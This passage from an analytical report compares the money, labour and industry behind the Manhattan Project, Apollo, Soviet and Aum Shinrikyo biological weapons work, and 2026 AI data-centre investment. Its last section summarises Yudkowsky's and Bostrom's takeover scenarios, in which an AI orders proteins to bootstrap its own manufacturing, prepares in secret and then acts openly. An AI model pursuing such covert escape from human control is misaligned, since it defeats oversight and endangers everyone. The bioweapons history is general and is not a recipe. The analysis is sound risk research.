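The two percentages measure slightly different things. The Manhattan Project's "plant" was probably a broader category than construction, and Apollo's contractors may have included some of the cost of their own factories in their prices. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Manhattan Project had to build its main factories, while NASA could use many that already existed.

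### Capacity that the missile programmes released

NASA's spending grew just as military demand for missiles was falling. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated the industry's sales, in billions of dollars:

| | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to the Defense Department | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Sold to NASA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| All missiles | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
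| All space vehicles | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Total sales | 19.2 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 24.2 |

Between 1962 and 1965, the aerospace industry's sales to NASA rose by $3.2 billion and its sales to the Defense Department fell by $2.9 billion, while its total sales grew by only 8%. These figures don't measure how many engineers and machinists moved from missiles to Moon rockets, but they suggest that Apollo replaced military work more than it added to the industry's workload.

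NASA was also lucky with its timing. In 1966 the Vietnam War increased demand for military aircraft, and employment in the aerospace industry rose by almost 15%, but NASA's workforce had already passed its peak. If the Moon programme had peaked a few years later, it would have had to compete much harder for the same workers, as the Manhattan Project did throughout its construction.

The space programme greatly enlarged a young part of the aerospace industry, the manufacture of space vehicles. Sales rose from $1 million in 1958 to $5.9 billion in 1966, although these totals include military spacecraft. Apollo was also an important early customer for integrated circuits, which it used in its guidance computer. A large project can create part of the industry it needs, but much of this growth took place in companies that already had factories, staff and other customers.

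### The base that Apollo's accounts leave out

Comparing Apollo's workforce with the whole aerospace industry gives a rough idea of how much existing industry stood behind it. The Aerospace Industries Association reports average employment of 1,298,000 in 1966, an increase of 14.6% over the year before. Employment in 1965, when NASA's workforce peaked, was therefore

1,298,000 ÷ 1.146 ≈ 1,133,000.

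NASA's 376,700 contractor employees were equivalent to a third of the aerospace industry's workforce. If 60% of them worked on Apollo, the project had about 226,000 contractor employees, equivalent to 20% of that workforce. Apollo's actual share of aerospace workers was probably lower, because some of NASA's contractors were universities, builders and computer companies.

Sales give a lower estimate. NASA bought 22% of the industry's output in 1965, and 60% of that is 13% of the industry's output. By these two estimates, for every aerospace worker on Apollo, four to seven others were building something else. Apollo did not need all of them, since many were making airliners or fighters, but their work helped keep the industry's suppliers in business and gave NASA a large pool of experienced people to hire from.

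The industry had also learned from earlier orders. From 1948 to 1960 it sold about $141 billion of goods, 82% of them to the Defense Department. Most of this money went on aircraft, so the $25 billion of missile sales better indicates the experience Apollo used most directly. A country starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this missile work before it could begin on a Moon rocket. It would not need to spend the full $25 billion, which would roughly double Apollo's bill, because the sales include missiles built in quantity for the armed forces.

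### A prestige project

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. That month Kennedy asked for a "space program which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The United States won the race to the Moon, but no military decision depended on the result. Both countries had already tested missiles that could reach each other's territory, and the landings did not reduce the threat from Soviet missiles.

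Apollo is therefore evidence of how much money, labour and industry a very difficult engineering project can absorb. Because it did not produce a decisive technology, it cannot show that developing one requires a project of that size.

Apollo's cost is also a poor guide to the cost of a weapon, because Apollo had to bring its crews home alive. Kennedy's deadline was fixed, so managers spent more to make the flights safe in time. They duplicated many systems so that a single failure would have only minor effects. A weapons programme can accept many more failures, as Germany did with the V-2.

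The government could also end Apollo once it had achieved its goal. If the country had relied on the Saturn V for its defence, it would have had to keep building the rocket. After six landings, NASA told Congress in its budget proposal that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

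## Biological weapons: from the Soviet Biopreparat to Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, or the poisons they make, to harm people, livestock or crops. The Soviet Union employed about 65,000 people on them, half as many as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make them with a far smaller organisation in the 1990s and failed. Biological weapons are still the usual example of mass harm without heavy industry, because a laboratory doesn't need uranium ore or a regional power system, and the organisms multiply by themselves.

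### The American wartime programme

President Roosevelt authorised an American biological warfare programme in May 1942. According to the National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997), he placed it in the Federal Security Agency, a civilian body, to avoid alarming the public about the country's vulnerability. The United States exchanged information and staff with Britain and Canada.

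The Army's Chemical Warfare Service had a larger budget and made its headquarters at Camp Detrick, a 92-acre airfield in Maryland. Oak Ridge covered about 59,000 acres. The Army first authorized about 540 military staff for the camp and had 1,770 there at the peak in 1945, or 1.4% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Three months after construction began, the Army added $3 million for five laboratories and a pilot plant, an amount the Manhattan Project spent in little more than a day in 1944.

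These figures leave out civilian employees, a test site on an island off Mississippi and a factory the Army planned in Indiana. Even a workforce five times as large would have been only 7% of the atomic project's. But the United States did not use biological weapons in the war, so the programme shows only that research on them could be cheap.

### The size of the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928 and greatly expanded the programme from the end of 1971 (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Within months of approving the expansion, the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The standard history is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. A review of it in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes the 65-year programme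 as the longest and largest of its kind.

Much of the later work took place in Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 and presented as a civilian organisation. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson divides the workforce as follows. The last row is the remainder of the total of 65,000.

| Organisation | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 30,000 |
| 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence | 15,000 |
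| Ministry of Agriculture | 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health, Academy of Sciences and others | 10,000 |

The division is rough. Smithson also writes that the 15th Directorate supplied most of Biopreparat's staff, so some people may be counted in both of the first two rows. The number of sites is uncertain too. Leitenberg and Smithson both give 40 to 50 facilities for the whole programme, but Smithson's counts for each organisation add up to about 75. Some of the health and academic institutes probably did only a little weapons work, and many Biopreparat plants also made ordinary medicines and veterinary products.

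A workforce of 65,000 kept for decades is a much larger commitment than a similar number hired for a wartime emergency. If the Soviet programme averaged half that number from 1972 to 1992, it used 650,000 person-years of labour, about 2.7 times the estimate for the Manhattan Project up to July 1945. That average is a guess, but it would have to be less than a fifth of 65,000 for the Soviet programme to have used less labour than the Manhattan Project. The figure of 65,000 also apparently leaves out the people who built the facilities.

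No reliable figure exists for the Soviet program's total cost. Smithson reports that in 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for new weapons and two production facilities. That averages $200 million a year, or about $3,000 for each of the 65,000 staff. The plan therefore probably covered only part of the budget, or the conversion into dollars greatly understates what the roubles bought. Biopreparat's director considered biological weapons far cheaper than the alternatives, but he was comparing them with a superpower's other weapons, so the program could still have been very expensive.

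### Why a state built on this scale

A military programme must produce an arsenal as well as laboratory results. Leitenberg lists the Soviet programme's research institutes, a large testing site on an island in the Aral Sea, delivery systems, and at least seven or eight plants held in reserve for mass production if a major war seemed likely. Reserve plants are expensive because the state has to build and maintain them even if it never uses them. Testing on an island helped keep accidents from spreading. In 1937, a scientist from an earlier military institute unknowingly carried plague to Moscow, where he and two others died, and the government moved the institute to an island.

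Secrecy added to the cost. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that the government classified the biological programme even more highly than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. New scientists were told not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, according to Smithson, and few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. These rules probably led groups to repeat one another's work and mistakes, although nobody has measured how many extra staff this required.

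The programme grew so large partly because it was a way to fund biology. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin's government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wanted the state to invest in modern biotechnology and concluded that the armed forces were most likely to pay for it. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the Communist Party's Central Committee would give nothing for ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential person behind the expansion.

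If they were right, part of the money went to building, under a military label, the modern biological science that the Soviet Union lacked. A country that already had this science could have spent less, so the 65,000 staff would not be a good measure of what a biological weapon requires. The Soviet Union did have a large industry that made medicines and food supplements by older methods, which gave Biopreparat a believable cover.

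The programme also borrowed much from abroad. After the war it used information about the Japanese programme and two books by a senior American scientist. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* adds that one Soviet munition closely resembled an American design whose details had been declassified. As with the atomic bomb, a follower could borrow ideas and still need a very large organisation.

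Fear of the United States helped the expansion win approval. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but Soviet officials were told that the American work had continued in secret, and many may have believed it. American intelligence also fed Moscow false reports of a hidden programme. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a horrendous mistake that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. In 2014, however, Leitenberg wrote that his interviews had persuaded him that the false reports did not affect the decision.

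### Whether biological weapons have ever been decisive

Before the expansion, some officers in the Soviet Ministry of Defence thought the existing biological weapons programme was ineffective and, with Soviet nuclear forces growing, unnecessary. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, later came to see modern biological weapons as potentially decisive in certain kinds of war. He has to infer this because the documents are still secret and none of the scientists he interviewed had clearance to see war plans. In most of the uses he considers likely, biological weapons would have been used during or after a nuclear exchange, adding to the nuclear damage.

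The programme's results were less impressive than its size suggests. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents along with ways of delivering them, but according to Leitenberg the stockpiles still contained only strains without genetic modification, after nearly twenty years of work in the new biology. The delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States. Leitenberg found no evidence for the often-repeated claim that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles.

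The Soviet Union could not use the weapons as a deterrent, because admitting that it had them would have exposed its violation of the treaty. In 1989 the director of one of the programme's main institutes defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. It was still running when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, though the weapons had given Moscow no visible advantage. It is unknown whether Russia ever completely ended the programme, because three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

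Japan made the most extensive use of biological weapons, in China before and during the Second World War. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) reports that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians, who died in these operations. Japan nevertheless lost the war. Most of the post-1945 programmes that Carus surveys, apart from the American and Soviet ones, were small and had crude means of spreading disease.

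The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons is also evidence against their military value. One stated reason was that they "lacked military usefulness", and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971–72. The decision does not prove that they would be useless to every country, because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons could give them up more easily than one with nothing else. No state has tried a large attack with the most dangerous agents of the Soviet programme. Biological weapons have been used for mass killing, but there is no recorded case in which they decided a war.

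### Aum Shinrikyo

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme the most extensive yet uncovered outside a state. The apocalyptic sect had money and scientifically trained members, and it pursued chemical and biological weapons in the first half of the 1990s. Claims about its total wealth vary too widely to show what the weapons work cost. The best account of that work, *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), describes the group's difficulties in trying to make both kinds of weapon.

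Much of the evidence comes from people who worked on the weapons. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that Danzig's team interviewed important members of the sect, including some on death row in Japan. Former members may misremember events or play down their own part, but they could explain failures that left little other evidence.

Aum's biological programme never produced a weapon that worked. Aum kept trying despite repeated failures, according to Bleek, so a brief or half-hearted attempt doesn't explain its lack of success. The chemical programme got further, and on 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured.

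Danzig explained the difference at the launch of the report's first edition (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He said a properly trained chemist can follow instructions and work with familiar substances, but "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Aum had money and a lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, but these were not enough to supply that experience.

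| | American wartime programme | Soviet programme | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942–45 | About 65 years | About five years at most |
| Staff | 1,770 military staff at Camp Detrick in 1945 | About 65,000 | – |
| Sites | One main centre, a test site and a planned factory | 40 to 50 | – |
| Outcome | Not used in the war | 13 agents tested, no confirmed use in war | Biological work failed; sarin killed 13 people in Tokyo |

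The sarin attack showed that a private group could make a chemical weapon and frighten a whole country without anything like a Manhattan Project. The attack did serious harm to a city, but it was not decisive, because it did not give Aum power over Japan or stop the state from responding. Police arrested the leaders within months, and courts later sentenced many of them to death.

After the attack, prominent American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back on these predictions about 25 years after Aum was active, no biological attack on that scale had occurred. Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state group or individual to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, the anthrax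 letters mailed in the United States in 2001. Two cases are too few to show how often a similar group would fail.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Danzig's point about hands-on experience is part of a wider theory about tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that analysts have overlooked tacit knowledge and therefore assumed that knowledge about biological weapons passes easily from one group to another. She studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that having the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon.

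In her account, a programme's success depends heavily on how it organises and manages its people. Scientists learn practical skills by working together, comparing results and correcting one another's mistakes. Frequent staff changes, bad management or mistrust disrupt this learning, and the loss does not appear in a budget. Secrecy is especially damaging because it also restricts what a programme's own scientists can learn from one another. She finds the same constraints in small programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's. A small group may therefore save money on buildings and staff but lack experienced colleagues who would notice its mistakes.

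The argument resembles Hymans's explanation of why badly managed states failed to build nuclear weapons, but biological weapons programmes have less machinery to buy. A country can at least test whether a centrifuge matches its specifications. Living material varies more, so working with it depends more on experience and judgement.

The Soviet programme fits the theory only partly. It was extremely secretive and took a long time to turn new science into weapons, as the theory would predict, but it still tested 13 agents. The need for tacit knowledge seems to have been an obstacle that a superpower could overcome by employing tens of thousands of people for decades. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) makes a stronger claim in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a later book with the same main title as the article. The book presents the development of biological weapons as difficult, slow and expensive, with results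 that rarely meet expectations whatever the investment.

### Cheaper tools

All this evidence comes from the past, and progress in biotechnology may lower the barriers. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the book for correcting the belief that biological weapons are trivially easy and cheap to make, but adds the qualification "given current technology". Work that needed a specialist in the 1970s can become a routine service or standard equipment, as happened with the machine tools used to make gas centrifuges.

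This reply is strongest where a tool replaces the skill itself. Cheap equipment is less useful to someone who can't tell whether an experiment has worked. Libya's unopened crates of centrifuge parts show that a buyer may never learn to use what it buys. Even with better tools, a secret group must still divide its work, keep its members loyal and avoid discovery. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence therefore supports caution about claims that any small group could make biological weapons today, but it can't be used to predict how high the barrier will be in ten years.

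### A trial of AI help for novices

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might supply some of the missing expertise by answering a novice's questions as they work. They already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. These tests do not measure whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model and carry it out by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out biology tasks in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. They registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently. Among the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

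If the two groups were almost equal in size, those percentages mean four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and a difference of one person is very weak evidence about the effect of the models. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial is better evidence that both groups found the work very hard. More than nine in ten novices failed to complete the sequence, even though they had a working laboratory and did not have to hide what they were doing.

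The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at guiding practical work. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have scientific training. In 2026 AI developers warned that stronger models could help well-resourced actors, who already have laboratories and skilled staff. A model might give them advice they would otherwise have to get by hiring another specialist or making the mistakes themselves.

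## AI data centres compared with Manhattan and Apollo

In the first quarter of 2026, companies invested the equivalent of about 0.8% of American GDP in AI data centres, chips and networking equipment inside the United States, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. That share equals NASA's at the height of the Moon programme and is about twice the Manhattan Project's in 1944. Even an AI that could later operate without a large industrial base would have been built using one.

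### AI investment as a share of GDP

Epoch AI adds up spending on computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment. For computers, it extends the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP to the present and counts all spending above that trend as AI. It takes construction spending from the Census Bureau and estimates networking spending from market research. If companies have cut back on ordinary office computers to pay for AI, the true AI share of GDP is higher than 0.8%.

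Company totals give a much larger share of GDP. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is about 2.3% of a $32 trillion annual GDP. Timing explains little of the gap, because the same four companies and Oracle spent about $150 billion in the first quarter, or about 2% of that quarter's GDP (Klein 2026, *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*).

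The company totals are higher because they include data centres in other countries and spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the totals could increasingly understate AI investment as these companies rent more of their data centres instead of building them.

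Other estimates are higher still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP. In a Brookings paper's central scenario, investment in American AI infrastructure, including power systems, averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

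| What is counted | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.42% |
| All NASA spending | Fiscal 1966 | 0.80% |
| AI investment inside the US | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure inside the US | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% |
| Four companies' planned investment, worldwide | 2026 | 2.3% |
| AI investment, worldwide | 2026 | About 3% |

The 0.8% figure is probably already out of date. The four companies' quarterly spending rose nearly 60% between the first and third quarters, by Fitzgerald's figures. If AI investment inside the United States grew as fast, it reached about 1.2% of GDP. Official statistics also show investment in information-processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

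### Electricity

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, was the largest in Epoch AI's ranking in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is about 3.5 times the average load at Oak Ridge in August 1945. By November, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, had overtaken Colossus 2, with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

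Epoch AI's figures measure how much power the computers could draw, excluding cooling. Epoch usually adds 20% for Amazon's sites, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts. The fairest comparison is with the power that Oak Ridge's transmission equipment could supply, which was 310 megawatts, or a quarter as much.

As a share of national generation, New Carlisle is much smaller than Oak Ridge was. Taking American generation as a round 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, the average output is

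4,400,000,000,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 502,000 megawatts,

and New Carlisle's share at full load is

1,240 ÷ 502,000 ≈ 0.25%.

Colossus 2's 946 megawatts, excluding cooling, would be 0.19% of US electricity, compared with about 0.9% for Oak Ridge. A single site would need about 4,400 megawatts to match Oak Ridge's share today. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft project in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, or about 2,700 with cooling.

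But an AI company can use many sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, all in the United States and running at full capacity, OpenAI would use about 2.4% of the country's electricity.

Power stations also take longer to build than data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI had earlier found that power stations of more than 3 gigawatts typically took about five years. Companies in a hurry therefore need existing plants with spare power, as the Army did in Tennessee, or smaller generators they can install quickly.

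### Chips, memory and generators

The Manhattan Project bought most of its equipment from American factories, while AI companies depend on a few suppliers, many of them abroad. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the leading AI chips, and it prints their finest details with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips also need very fast memory. According to Soto and colleagues, two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips and about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

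American trade figures show that much of the equipment is imported. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted from it. The 0.8% therefore measures companies' spending, much of which paid for production in other countries. The country listed in the trade figures can also be misleading, since computers imported from Mexico mostly contain Taiwanese chips, as Apricitas points out.

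Power equipment is another bottleneck. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines. In late September Anthropic reportedly committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Observer attributes the report to the Financial Times and adds that Reuters could not confirm it.

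The American government gave General Groves's orders priority with suppliers. It can still do this with domestic suppliers under the Defense Production Act, but it has no such power over factories in Taiwan or South Korea. AI companies instead reserve supplies through long contracts. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027.

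Contracts cannot make suppliers build faster, and neither could priority ratings. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Computers and related equipment had been getting cheaper for decades, but their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. The same commentary describes a shortage of construction workers, which it attributes partly to deportations. It also reports that construction of commercial structures other than data centres has fallen since early 2025.

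China's lack of access to the best chips may limit the computing capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This is one site and does not measure China's total capacity.

### What a national AI project could buy

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated what such a project could achieve if the government pooled private companies' computing resources and the project's spending reached the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA at their peaks.

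The calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8% of GDP in 2025, the same share that NASA received during Apollo. It also assumes that about 80% of the money buys chips and that the computing a dollar buys grows 30% a year. If all these chips then worked on one AI model for 100 days, at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much computing.

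Epoch AI also projected sales to American customers by Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. On that trend, the United States would have chips equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 model, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the number used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. It thought a national project could reach this level about two years sooner than the existing trend would.

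The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI thought this was manageable because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and 7.4 gigawatts of such capacity might cost only about $8 billion. The estimate does not fully account for the time developers need to run smaller experiments before a very large one. It also leaves out the price increases that such a large buyer would cause. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

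Since then, private companies' spending has reached NASA's share of GDP without a national project, but nobody has combined their computers. By the end of 2025, the world's AI companies and cloud providers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and the total in use had been tripling each year. The most powerful single site, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.4 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That is about a twentieth of the 27 million in the national project.

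According to Epoch AI, the record for one site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1.4 million to 27 million in about two and a half years. A company could reach 27 million sooner by training one model across several sites.

### Revenue as purchasing power

AI companies might not need a government to pay for a project of this size. The share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak would be about $128 billion today. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and rose to about $17 billion in the third. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

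The table multiplies these third-quarter figures by four. An asterisk marks amounts that depend on OpenAI's unaudited figures. Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, but they may also be unaudited, because companies usually publish part-year results before an audit.

| | Yearly rate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to today's GDP | $128 billion | 0.40% |
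| Anthropic's revenue | $68 billion | 0.21% |
| OpenAI's revenue* | $40 billion | 0.13% |
| Revenue of both companies* | $108 billion | 0.34% |
| Operating costs of both companies* | $154 billion | 0.48% |

The combined revenue is approximate because the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's sales have also grown since the third quarter began. By the end of November they were running at about $50 billion a year but had not risen for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

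Neither company can spend its revenue freely, because serving customers already uses up much of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. Together the two companies therefore had operating costs of about $38.5 billion in three months, a yearly rate above the Manhattan Project's peak share. Adding these costs to the investment figures would count some spending twice, because the companies' rent helps pay for the data centres that cloud providers build.

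Savings and new investment matter more than revenue for a sudden project. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. That is slightly more than the Manhattan Project's costliest year would come to at the same share of today's GDP. In November Anthropic expected to raise another $84.6 billion by selling shares at the middle of its price range.

### Many companies and no single aim

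The Manhattan Project had one customer and one goal, while AI investment comes from many competing companies with their own plans. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to running other companies' models, recommending posts and advertisements, generating images and sound, and work in biology and robotics. Even the leading developers use much of their share to answer customers' questions.

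AI companies also duplicate one another's work. In the Manhattan Project, the Army could link its three enrichment plants, but no one has the authority to make Google and OpenAI combine their data centres. The 0.8% of GDP therefore supports several rival projects, each with a much smaller share.

The workforces are hard to compare for a similar reason. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That is about twice as many as Los Alamos had at the end of the war, but only 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. This count excludes the people who build the data centres and make the chips, who would have been on the payroll if Anthropic had organised its work as the Army did.

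The spending may become more concentrated. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. If the figure is right and SpaceX carries out the plan, one company will spend about the same share of GDP as NASA did at its peak.

Anthropic and OpenAI could also take over much of the capacity that others use now. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide AI investment more than doubled every year. If that investment were $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2029, an eighth of today's American GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only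 if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

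## Could superior knowledge replace the industrial base?

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched how an AI might go from an internet connection to advanced manufacturing in about a week. The AI designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and uses them as crude molecular tools to build better ones. It needs no mines, power stations or factories of its own. If something like this is possible, Oak Ridge and Hanford were so large because their builders knew too little, and a better-informed project could do without most of that industry.

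### The argument

Three claims support this conclusion:

1. Past projects were expensive largely because their builders did not know what would work.
2. A superintelligence would find much cheaper processes than people did.
3. At least one decisive technology can begin in a small laboratory and then build its own plant.

Cheaper processes and fewer mistakes would only reduce a project's cost. To do without an industrial base entirely, an AI would need a technology that can grow from a small laboratory.

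Yudkowsky calls the AI's aim "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience a year every 31 seconds, so it would have a strong reason to stop relying on humans to act for it. Yudkowsky presents the protein route as one he could imagine, not as the best one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" in a field only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from an online reading group on the book. One of these fields is technology research, so an AI that only matched Los Alamos would fall far short of this standard. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly.

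Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the book's takeover scenario deliberately leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably develop something at least that powerful, but their argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on it.

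### Costs that came from ignorance

The Manhattan Project cost more because its leaders didn't know in advance which methods would work. Choosing only plutonium would have cut the cost to about $701 million, or 37% of the actual total. But this estimate assumes a builder who knows which of the wartime methods will work, so it leaves out any method that nobody had thought of in 1942. A superintelligence would have its greatest advantage in finding such methods.

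In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that a country needs large, visible plants to build a nuclear bomb, whereas "only missing knowledge" stood between humanity and dangerous AI, because computers were already everywhere. He asked readers to imagine that cars and ships had run on small amounts of enriched uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In that world, the idea alone would have been nearly enough to build a bomb.

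Superior knowledge can replace most of the industrial effort only if someone has already made the scarce materials for another purpose. The Manhattan Project could use Congo uranium ore already stored in New York, but it had to produce its own enriched uranium and plutonium.

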